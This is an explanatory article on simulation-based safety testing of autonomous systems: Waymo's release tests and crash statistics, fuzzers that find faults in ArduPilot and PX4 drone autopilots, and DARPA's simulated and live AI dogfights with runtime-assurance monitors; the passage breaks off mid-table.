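Waymo's software-in-the-loop simulator runs the car's actual perception, prediction and planning software. To reproduce the real car's delays, the engineers delay each module's output by the 95th percentile of that module's latency on the road.

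Each scenario is assessed for whether there was a collision and, if so, how likely it was to injure someone seriously. When two vehicles collide, a model based on conservation of momentum calculates how much each one's velocity changes. If a car at 30 miles per hour hits a stationary car of the same mass and they move off together, each car's velocity changes by 15 miles per hour. Statistical curves fitted to past crashes convert that change and the direction of impact into a probability of serious injury. For pedestrians and cyclists, the curves use the speed of impact instead.

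A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the probability of serious injury reaches 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Such cutoffs ignore how far the probability is above or below them. By the Chandler estimates, three of the four milder collisions would still count, including the one where the risk more than halved, from 29% to 12%.

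To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver. It must meet this standard in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, so good results with cyclists can't offset bad ones with turning cars. It must also meet the standard for all vehicles combined and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined. The intercept in the response-time formula sets how demanding the standard is, and small changes to it matter. If a car braking hard from 30 miles per hour would stop just short of an obstacle, braking a fifth of a second later would make it hit the obstacle at about 15. Waymo sets a stricter intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, but the paper gives no value for either.

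Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criteria. They give no collision counts for the software or the model driver, so readers can't tell whether it passed by a wide margin or by one collision. Even the counts wouldn't give a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur. The team also chose scenarios that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the model driver, which makes the comparison sensitive but the mix less like ordinary traffic.

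Waymo's team reviewed 419 collisions, all started by other road users, that simulation predicted would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. The scenario library had nothing similar to 106 of them (25%), many of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing situations, but a quarter is a large share to discover so late. The figure is a rare published estimate of how incomplete such a library can be.

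The other check repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software before each launch. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with the real one or ahead of it. Both conditions sensibly favour a pessimistic simulator, but comparing total collisions can still hide individual tests where the simulator misses a collision that happened on the track. The repeats also use only soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't check the 52% of scenarios that involve another vehicle.

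### The record on the road

Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers. Its human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, without freeways. Analysts then weight it towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo gives these results to the end of June 2026:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
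|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals follow from the number of crashes behind each rate (about 3, 80 and 183) if we treat the human benchmark as exact. The uncertainty about the benchmark is harder to quantify. For injuries of any kind, Waymo's analysts assume that 32% of human crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% figure would be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment, but it is based on three crashes and excludes cases until Waymo can obtain the police report.

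An earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction has therefore persisted as the mileage grew almost fivefold.

Outside researchers also find a reduction, though a smaller one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below the human rate. This estimate is based on 64 crashes and has an interval of roughly 60% to 76%. The results differ much more for San Francisco, where the institute found 35% fewer reportable crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer injury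 crashes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they use different years, outcomes and benchmarks, but the size of the advantage depends on such choices.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits that the institute's researchers acknowledged. Waymo ran no driverless trips on freeways during the study, and its cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

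### Which predictions the record can test

The Chandler study and the road record use similar crash types, so we can compare the two. The middle columns give the number of injury crashes that human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage and the number that Waymo's cars had.

| Crash type | Avoided in the Chandler simulations | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
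| Junction, between vehicles | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The pattern of crashes on public roads agrees with the simulations. The simulations suggested that the software would prevent nearly all crashes except those in which it was hit from behind, and front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types across driverless-car companies without using mileage, also finds that its results agree in direction with those of the crash-rate studies for junction and single-vehicle crashes.

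The match in the percentages deserves less weight, because the Chandler crashes were all fatal, while most of those on public roads caused minor injuries. Several of the simulated groups also contain very few crashes, and the software has changed repeatedly since February 2021. Head-on crashes fit the pattern less well. The software avoided all three in simulation, but on public roads Waymo's cars have been in nine in which an airbag deployed. Human drivers would be expected to have 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.

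The simulations may have been too pessimistic about rear impacts. In the simulated Chandler crashes, Waymo's software did not improve the outcome for any of the three cars struck from behind. But in the institute's study, according to Smart Cities Dive, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. A driver who would have hit the car ahead in one of the old crashes may get more warning from a car that slows early and smoothly, but a simulation can't show this if the driver behind doesn't respond to the car ahead. This also matters for release testing, because Waymo's tests don't count impacts to the rear of its car or simulate a following driver who is surprised by its braking.

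Some independent evidence supports the claim that the software does not start serious crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one it judged most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a front wheel came off. The collision-avoidance tests exclude mechanical and sensor failures, which Waymo assesses separately.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's estimates. Its safety page instead refers readers to the Chandler simulations, so the simulations are being used in place of the road evidence needed to test them. The road record also cannot show that the software is safer than an attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive. The road benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and distracted drivers,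 which is an easier standard than the one in Waymo's own release tests.

### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

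Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17, before it filed the recall. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after November 17. This is worrying but does not prove that the correction failed. Waymo's mileage was growing quickly, and schools had reason to watch its cars more closely, so the count could have risen while the rate per mile fell. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. The regulator has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

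Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, which helps explain how the company's crash figures could be so good despite the fault. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone passes a collision-avoidance test and adds nothing to the crash rate. The danger is that a child could step out from behind the bus. To catch the fault in simulation, testers need a scenario with a stopped school bus and a rule that fails any car that moves off before the lights and stop arm allow it. Such a rule would belong in the separate scenario tests of basic driving competence that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes.

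The latest recalls follow the same pattern. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on November 30, 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. In both cases, vehicles failed to obey a temporary instruction, and a library built largely from past crashes is unlikely to contain many such cases.

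### What outsiders can check

New Waymo software must pass other checks besides collision-avoidance tests. Engineers also analyse hazards, test the hardware, and run *simulated deployments*, in which the new software drives through situations recorded on earlier trips. These cover far more miles than test cars could, and they can reveal failures that nobody thought to write a scenario for. Waymo then assembles the results into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After launch, it uses the crash record to check this whole process.

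People outside the company can examine that check much more closely than the process itself. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage, its benchmark figures and an identifier for each crash, which links to the report Waymo filed with the regulator. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still call the road data incomplete. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that its methods have passed peer review.

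The published result of the collision-avoidance tests is only that the software passed. To check this, an outsider would need at least the collision counts for the software and the model driver in each of the 35 groups, along with the matched results of the 70 track repeats. The track results would allow an estimate of how often the software passed a test in simulation but collided on the track. That check is becoming more important because a growing share of new scenarios uses artificial sensor data, according to Kusano and colleagues, who say that relying heavily on such data requires a validated simulation of the sensors.

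## Drone autopilots: finding faults in simulation and confirming them in flight

ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source drone autopilots, run in free simulators, so anyone can test them, whereas outsiders cannot rerun Waymo's release tests. Researchers have found hundreds of faults in these simulators. Two teams then checked whether the faults they had found also appeared on physical vehicles, and many did. It is much less clear how often those faults would bring down a drone in ordinary use, because the searches were not designed to measure how often the triggering conditions arise.

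### The autopilot and its simulated drone

An autopilot reads the drone's sensors, estimates its position and tilt, compares them with where the drone should be, and adjusts the motors many times a second. For a software-in-the-loop test, engineers compile the same flight code to run on a desktop computer. The PX4 autopilot can connect to several simulators, according to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025). Gazebo, a common choice, receives the motor commands, calculates how a drone of a given weight and thrust would move, and sends back sensor readings. The operator's ground-station program exchanges the same messages with the simulated drone as with a real one, so testers can upload a route or change a setting in mid-flight. Simulated flight is useful because some faults in this software have symptoms that appear only in the air, according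 to *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021).

Software-in-the-loop tests run the real flight code without the real sensors, onboard processor, motors or radio. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor noise, hardware delays, motor failures and electrical faults among the effects these tests cannot reproduce accurately. For example, testers can add random noise to a simulated accelerometer, but it poorly approximates the vibration of a particular frame with a chipped propeller.

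Simulators also model wind poorly. Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024), in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, explain that popular simulators offer steady wind or statistical turbulence, neither of which accounts for buildings and terrain, so a simulated drone never encounters the gusts that occur at the corner of a tower block. They cite Aquila, Meta's aircraft for providing internet access, which crashed after an unexpected gust. Simulators also tend to leave out fluctuating satellite signals, radio interference and poor connections to the operator.

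### One search, step by step

A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds software varied inputs to make it misbehave. Most fuzzers look for crashes. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) presents one that also looks for flights that break a written safety rule. The team took 56 rules from the manuals and code comments of the ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi autopilots. Under one rule, ArduPilot's parachute may open only if the motors are armed and the drone is above a minimum altitude, not climbing, and not in a flip or acrobatic mode.

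The tested version of ArduPilot had 1,140 settings, 58 operator commands and 168 simulated environmental factors, such as wind speed. PGFuzz analyses the code and makes trial flights to find out which of these can affect the quantities in the rules. This left 209 settings and a combined total of 150 commands and environmental factors.

The program then needs a measure of how close a flight is to breaking the rule. It gives each relevant condition a number that is positive when the condition holds:

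- *open*: 1 if the parachute is open, otherwise −1
- *disarmed*: 1 if the motors are disarmed, otherwise −1
- *mode*: 1 if the drone is in a forbidden mode, otherwise −1
- *climb*: (altitude now − altitude before) / altitude now
- *low*: (minimum altitude − altitude now) / minimum altitude

distance to violation = −min(open, max(disarmed, mode, climb, low))

The formula uses a maximum because any one of the last four conditions makes it wrong to open the parachute. It uses a minimum because the parachute must also be open for the flight to break the rule. A negative distance means the flight has broken the rule.

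In an example from Kim and colleagues, the minimum altitude is 100 metres, and the drone is at 104 metres and climbing, with its parachute closed. *Open* is −1, so the distance is 1. The fuzzer sends the command to open the parachute, and at the next reading the drone has climbed to 106 metres. *Climb* is now 2/106, or about 0.02, and *low* is −0.06, so the distance is −0.02. Before opening the parachute, ArduPilot had checked the altitude but none of the other conditions.

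The distance stayed at 1 until the parachute opened, so by itself it gave the search no direction. PGFuzz therefore also follows the separate numbers and remembers any input that raised one of them. The full search works like this:

1. Pick one of the relevant inputs at random.
2. Give it a random value, or reuse a value that helped earlier.
3. Apply it in the simulator, filter noise out of the readings and recalculate the numbers.
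4. Stop if the distance is negative. Otherwise repeat, and move to another rule after 1,000 inputs or two hours.
5. After a violation, replay the flight with one input left out at a time, to find a short list that still breaks the rule.

The search found 156 faults in about 48 hours. Random inputs from the reduced set found 63 and random inputs from the full set found 36, all of them arithmetic errors that crash the program. Unlike adaptive stress testing, PGFuzz does not favour probable failures, so a fault on its list may need a combination of inputs that no operator would use. PGFuzz broke 15 of the 56 rules, but the other 41 may still be breakable because of the limit in step 4.

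*RVFUZZER*, an earlier tool by Kim, Kim and colleagues, needs no written rules for each function. It measures the gap between the drone's actual motion and the controller's target motion, averaged over a short period, and reports a fault if the gap grows too large. It also checks whether the controller is still following the mission. To find a setting's safe range, it first tries the value halfway between the default and the maximum. If the drone flies normally, the next value is halfway from there to the maximum, and if not, halfway back to the default. The search ends when two successive values are almost the same, and a second search covers the range below the default.

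This takes few flights, but it assumes that a setting only gets more dangerous as it moves away from the default. PGFuzz found a filter setting that violates this assumption. The drone flew normally when the setting was zero or at its default, but could crash at a tiny value in between.

### What happened on real vehicles

Kim and colleagues write that they could reproduce every rule violation PGFuzz found on a real quadcopter, though they do not describe those tests. Wang and colleagues give a more detailed account. Their fuzzer looks for mistakes in the formulas that ArduPilot uses to update its internal variables, and tests the settings and commands that seem to feed into each formula. It found 87 faults in simulated quadcopters, planes and ground vehicles, 78 of them previously unknown. The team then tried to reproduce them on one real vehicle of each kind. Sorting their list by effect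 gives these counts:

| Effect in simulation | Faults found | Reproduced on a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft falls to the ground | 26 | 20 |
| Vehicle leaves its route | 15 | 10 |
| Control software crashes | 46 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 45 |

Most of the 42 faults that the team could not reproduce depend on settings that exist only in the simulator, such as its update rate. Others need conditions that the team could not recreate, such as strong wind, so they remain untested and may be real faults. Failing to reproduce these 42 faults therefore does not mean that the simulator is wrong half the time.

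A high reproduction rate is plausible for faults of this kind, because code that fails to check a setting on a desktop computer will also fail to check it on a drone. The car failures at GoMentum, which also depended on perception and timing, recurred less reliably. Both drone teams tested only simulated failures on real vehicles, so their results do not show how often a flight that passes in simulation would fail in the air. Those failures would include faults in the hardware and radio links that the simulation leaves out.

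The searches also miss many faults that the simulator could reveal. Wang and colleagues found that PGFuzz could have detected only 8 of the 87 faults their own tool found. The two tools look for different kinds of mistake, so some difference is expected, but with so little overlap, neither tool's list is likely to be close to complete.

### Starting from a recorded flight

Fuzzers can produce flights unlike any a drone makes in service. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella avoid this by starting from the log of a real flight. Their method, Surrealist, replicates the flight and its surroundings in simulation and helps testers find harder cases that still resemble it (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024, *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*). For example, if the log shows a drone swerving around a wall, Surrealist adjusts a simulated obstacle until the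 simulated drone takes nearly the same path, then moves the obstacle slightly to test whether the drone passes too close.

The recorded flight lets testers compare the simulator with reality in one case, and small changes keep the new tests close to that case. However, the simulated path can closely match the real one even when the rebuilt scene is wrong. If wind pushed the real drone half a metre sideways and the simulator has no wind, the program may reproduce the path by putting the wall half a metre out of place. The new tests then start from the wrong surroundings. Testers can guard against this by measuring the real obstacles, or by checking the rebuilt scene against a second flight that was not used to fit it.

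### When a repeated test gives a different verdict

Since 2024, the workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) has also held an annual competition on obstacle avoidance. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes the task, in which entrants write programs that place obstacles in the path of a simulated drone running PX4's avoidance software. They score points for layouts that bring the drone close to an obstacle and differ from one another. A flight within 1.5 metres of an obstacle counts as dangerous.

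*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the program that won overall in the 2025 competitions at SBFT and a related conference, ICST. The program generates layouts pseudo-randomly and estimates the flight path with a simplified simulator that runs about ten times as fast as the full one. Only layouts that look dangerous go on to the full simulator. In the time needed for 100 full runs, such a program could screen 500 layouts and still make 50 full runs. The drawback is a second reality gap, between the two simulators. A dangerous layout that appears safe in the fast simulator never gets a full test.

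The same test may not produce the same result twice in the full simulator either. The autopilot, the avoidance software and the simulator are separate programs, and heavy load on the computer can change when their messages arrive. A difference of a few milliseconds may decide whether the drone passes an obstacle on the left or the right. Results from the repeated car simulations for GoMentum varied in a similar way. Birchler and colleagues suggest running each test in several simulators with different physics to get more consistent results, but repeating it in the same simulator is an easier first step.

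Suppose a layout brings the drone too close in 30% of runs. A single run misses the problem 70% of the time, and testers need nine runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing it, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04.

A search makes this worse by selecting the runs that happened to fail. If 900 of 1,000 layouts have a 1% chance of failure and the other 100 have a 50% chance, one run of each produces about 59 failures (9 + 50). If testers repeat those 59 runs, only about 25 (43%) fail again. The search also discards about 50 of the 100 risky layouts because they passed their single run.

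The result would be 43% even if the second set of runs took place in the same simulator. If the testers had gone straight to a real drone, they might have attributed the other 57% to the reality gap. To measure the gap properly, they need to estimate how often each layout fails in simulation, then compare that rate with the failure rate over repeated real flights.

### From a list of faults to a vulnerability assessment

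A change of settings alone can trigger 120 of the 156 faults that PGFuzz found. An operator could make such a change by mistake, and an attacker with access to the drone's configuration or its link to the ground could make it deliberately. An attacker with that much control could also stop the motors. Kim and colleagues and Wang and colleagues argue that monitoring software would easily notice a command to stop the motors, whereas an unusual setting looks innocent. This is a fair point, but it means that many of these faults only make sabotage harder to detect for attackers who could already carry it out.

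Weather can also contribute to failures. Wang and colleagues describe a fault, since repaired, in how ArduPilot followed routes. The software moved an imaginary target along the route and never let it slow below a tenth of its normal speed. In strong wind, the target could reach a waypoint while the drone was still hundreds of metres away, and the software would record the waypoint as reached.

Knowing what triggers a fault is not enough to estimate how likely it is. RVFuzzer tested PX4's limit on how far a drone may tilt. In still air, 0.4% of the permitted range was unsafe. This rose to 9% in medium wind and 17% in strong wind, because a drone that cannot tilt far enough cannot hold its course. These percentages are not probabilities of failure, since operators do not choose settings at random from the whole range. An assessor would need to know which values operators use and how often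 they fly in such wind. The likelihood of failure also depends on the drone, because one with stronger motors may cope better.

Faults also differ in their consequences. Wang and colleagues classed 15 of the faults they studied as security-critical, 31 as safety-related and 41 as usability problems that normally have no physical effect. A drone that falls on a crowd can do more harm than one that falls on a field, so the same fault may need a different ranking for each operator.

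Finally, the assessor must determine whether the fault also occurs on the hardware in use. Agrawal and colleagues propose testing in order of increasing realism, from single components through simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests to field flights, so that dangerous failures appear before the field flights. Each result applies only to the software version tested. For example, PGFuzz found that a missing check could stop PX4 from entering its emergency mode after losing satellite navigation. Developers had removed the check during an update.

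The number of faults on the list reflects none of this, and it also depends on how researchers count. RVFuzzer's 89 faults concern only 63 settings, because one setting could count twice, once for a wrong range in the manual and once for a missing check in the code. Of PGFuzz's 156 faults, 84 are the same failure to check that a setting is within its documented range, repeated for different settings.

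An invented example shows how counting faults can mislead about risk. Suppose 80 settings lack a range check, and for each one, an operator enters a dangerous value once in a million flights, making the drone fall. Together they cause 80 falls per million flights. Another fault makes the drone miss a waypoint whenever the wind is strong, which happens in one flight in 1,000, and one in 50 of those flights ends in a fall. That fault causes 20 falls per million flights, a fifth of the total, though it is only one of 81 faults.

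The best order of repair also depends on how much work each repair takes. If one piece of code could check all 80 settings, developers should probably write that first, but if each setting needs its own check, they should fix the wind fault first. ArduPilot's developers acknowledged 79 of the faults that PGFuzz found but declined to repair 71 of them, all of which were missing range checks. They argued that users are responsible for the values they enter and that so many checks could exhaust the memory of small onboard processors. They later told Wang and colleagues that for some settings no single range suits every drone, because different motor controllers stop at different signal levels. A manufacturer that knows its own hardware can set those limits better than the autopilot's developers can.

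## AI fighter pilots: from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

In August 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced human 5–0 in simulated dogfights between F-16 fighter jets. AI software was flying a real F-16 by December 2022, and in September 2023 flew one against another F-16 flown by a human. Both the simulated and real flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. The simulated contest measured skill in a heavily simplified fight, and the real flights showed mainly that engineers could test such software safely in the air. Unlike the drone autopilots, whose developers wrote the control rules by hand, these AI pilots had learned their tactics in simulation. An error in the simulator could therefore distort their flying as well as their scores.

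### The rules of the simulated fight

Eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. In the first of three rounds they flew against five computer opponents, as Host (2020) reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the opponents and the simulator.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes the simulator and the AI with which Lockheed Martin's team came second. The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source flight model, to calculate the F-16's movement and rotation in three dimensions. The AI received data on both aircraft and set its throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder 50 times per simulated second. The data always included the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining "health", because the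 simulator added no sensor errors.

Nobody fired a simulated shell. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. The damage per second was

damage rate = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

This gives 1 at 500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. The cone was about 105 feet across at its far end and 17 feet at its near end. Close shots therefore did more damage but needed better aim. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

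These rules shaped what the AI learned. Lockheed's system chose ten times a second among three separately trained controllers. Training rewarded two of them for pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack head-on as well as from behind.

Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, won the tournament with an AI called Falco, which then fought a human pilot with the call sign "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes Banger as a recent graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. He had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Falco won all five fights by turning hard from the start and taking shots at steep angles. At the first trial nine months earlier, the AI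 pilots had struggled just to fly the aircraft.

### What the 5–0 score measured

After five wins out of five, the AI's true win probability could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. That bound applies only to this pilot under these rules. But the result probably did not depend on one company's design, because Lockheed's AI also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0.

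A win rate depends on the opponent too. One of Lockheed's ways of flying won more often against aggressive AI opponents than against defensive ones (28 wins on average, compared with 22), while another did slightly better against defensive ones. Starting positions also affected the results. Any claim about how well an AI dogfights therefore has to specify the opponents and starting positions as well as the aircraft.

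The biggest simplification was that Falco had perfect information about its opponent. A real pilot has to find the other aircraft, judge its movement by eye or radar, and avoid losing sight of it. Falco's much-praised aim relied on exact data that no real sensor provides. Aiming was also easier because damage began as soon as the nose pointed at the opponent. A real cannon shell takes about a second to travel 3,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim well ahead of a crossing target. The contest also had no missiles, wingmen or other aircraft.

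Simulation also helped Banger, who did not have to endure the high acceleration of a hard turn, which tires a human but not software. The net effect of all these differences is hard to estimate. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

Lockheed's team also found that the same fight could end differently on different computers. The same software, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million, perhaps because the graphics processors rounded numbers differently. Over thousands of time steps, the difference could grow until a win became a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting the AI's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two.

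Sensor errors in a real aircraft are far larger than one part in a million, so no flight will exactly match its simulation. The AI's win rate may not change, however, since some losses may become wins while some wins become losses. As with the drone tests, engineers should compare rates over many runs rather than single results, or use quantities that vary less, such as how fast the aircraft turns at a given speed.

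### Twenty-one flights in the X-62A

In early December 2022, developers loaded their AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft then made several flights over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A can imitate how other aircraft fly. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the research director of the Air Force's test pilot school compares it to a simulator laboratory crammed into an F-16.

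The programme made 21 flights in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a live opponent, which Sandboxx identifies as an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base calls these flights the first close-range dogfights between an AI and a human in real aircraft, and cites them as evidence that the X-62A can fly such AI safely. The AI did not have to win to support that claim, which differs from the one suggested by the 5–0 score.

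The 21 flights are also too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all of them had used the same software and none had failed, the failure probability could be as high as 13% per flight. In fact, the software changed by an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight, so later flights tested a different system from earlier ones.

An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which also tests AI pilots on the X-62A, says flying them after simulated training is critical to check how live flight differs from the simulator. AlphaDogfight's simplifications suggest where differences may arise. Real data about the other aircraft contain errors and arrive late, and the engine and control surfaces may respond differently from those in the flight model. The 100,000 changed lines of code do not measure this reality gap, because developers also change software to add functions or improve tactics. To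 measure it, engineers would have to repeat each flown engagement in the simulator from the same starting positions, then compare the turns, speeds and distances.

### Letting untested software fly

Safety pilots rode in the X-62A, ready to take over. The aircraft also has a "safety trip" system that disconnects the experimental software if the aircraft reaches set limits. The research laboratory credits this system with letting engineers update an AI pilot from flight data and fly it again within hours.

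The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this approach *runtime assurance*. A simpler, predictable program monitors the AI and steers the vehicle to safety if necessary. Once testers have validated the monitor, they need less evidence about the AI, because a bad decision should no longer cause an accident.

This means that much of the safety case depends on the monitor, whose limits are hard to define. For example, a rule that keeps an aircraft above the ground has to account for descent rate as well as height. An aircraft that is descending at speed *v* and can accelerate upwards at *a* needs a height of v²/(2a) to stop its descent. With a net upward acceleration of three times gravity, that is about 470 feet at a descent rate of 300 feet per second and 1,860 feet at 600. In practice, the rule also has to account for bank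 angle, speed and the time needed to roll level. The limits must be tight enough to prevent danger without ending many useful tests early.

After an intervention, testers also can't see what the AI would have done next. They can count the intervention as a failure, which may be too harsh, or simulate the rest of the flight, as Waymo did for car trips after its test drivers took over.

The Department of Defense recommends moving up to expensive aircraft in stages. Developers can start with a simulated flight model, move to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then use the X-62A before installing the software in the aircraft it is meant for. Each stand-in lets them find faults at lower cost. But a result from the X-62A may not apply to a drone with a different shape, engine and sensors, so the software must also be tested in its intended aircraft.

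### Real aircraft with simulated company

Testers can make live tests more useful by adding simulated opponents. The military divides the participants in such tests into three groups. *Live* participants are real people or software in real vehicles, *virtual* ones are real people operating simulated vehicles, and *constructive* ones are simulated people operating simulated vehicles. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive participants and adding the others as the system matures.

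Johns Hopkins APL built a network of this kind for teams of unmanned aircraft. It adds simulated teammates, moving targets and threats to missions flown by real aircraft. Like the virtual traffic around the Michigan team's car, these simulated elements let testers stage a crowded or violent situation without risking a collision. APL developed the network from a system called TACE, and Lutz describes plans to bring TACE to the Edwards test range.

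If the aircraft receives its simulated opponent's position as data, the test does not assess perception, as on the Michigan team's track. Such a mixed test can show that an AI pilot can fly the right manoeuvre in a real jet, but not whether it can manage without the perfect information that AlphaDogfight provided.

### Choosing which live tests to make

Testers still have to decide how to use a small number of flights. The Department of Defense recommends starting with a large batch of cheap simulated runs, often of a single component. Testers then set aside the conditions in which the software clearly fails or easily succeeds, since more tests there would add little, and run more realistic tests in the rest. If the two sets of results disagree, the usual cause is a mistaken assumption or model in the simulated batch. Testers correct the mistake, repeat the earlier tests and move on to more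 components or wider operating conditions.

The near miss at GoMentum happened in a test that the simulated car had passed comfortably. This is a reason to reserve some live tests for randomly chosen conditions that are expected to be easy.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, automate the search for informative conditions. Their method, which they also present in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2018), looks for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. Unlike adaptive stress testing, it does not look for the most probable failure. It works as follows:

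1. Simulate a first set of scenarios spread across the whole range of conditions.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This statistical model predicts the score of any untested scenario, how steeply scores change around it, and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Simulate more scenarios where the predicted change is steep and the uncertainty is high, then update the model and repeat.
4. Group the completed runs by outcome, and pair runs that are close together but ended differently. The closest pairs mark the boundaries and become candidates for live tests.

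A search guided only by steepness would keep returning to the first boundary it found, while one guided only by uncertainty would eventually spread its runs evenly and waste most of them.

Mullins and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to cross a two-kilometre area, reach a goal and return before its battery ran out. The search varied six numbers, the coordinates of three square obstacles. The vehicle turned back whenever it estimated that the remaining route was too long for its battery, so moving an obstacle slightly could turn a completed mission into an early return.

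### An example with two parameters

An invented mission with only two parameters shows why live tests near a boundary are useful. An underwater vehicle moves through the water at 2 metres per second. It travels 2,000 metres to a goal, plus a detour of *d* metres around an obstacle, then returns 2,000 metres against a current of *c* metres per second. The mission takes

time in seconds = (2,000 + d)/2 + 2,000/(2 − c)

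The simulated battery lasts 2,420 seconds. Twenty runs on a coarse grid give these results:

| Current (m/s) | No detour | 200 m | 400 m | 600 m | 800 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
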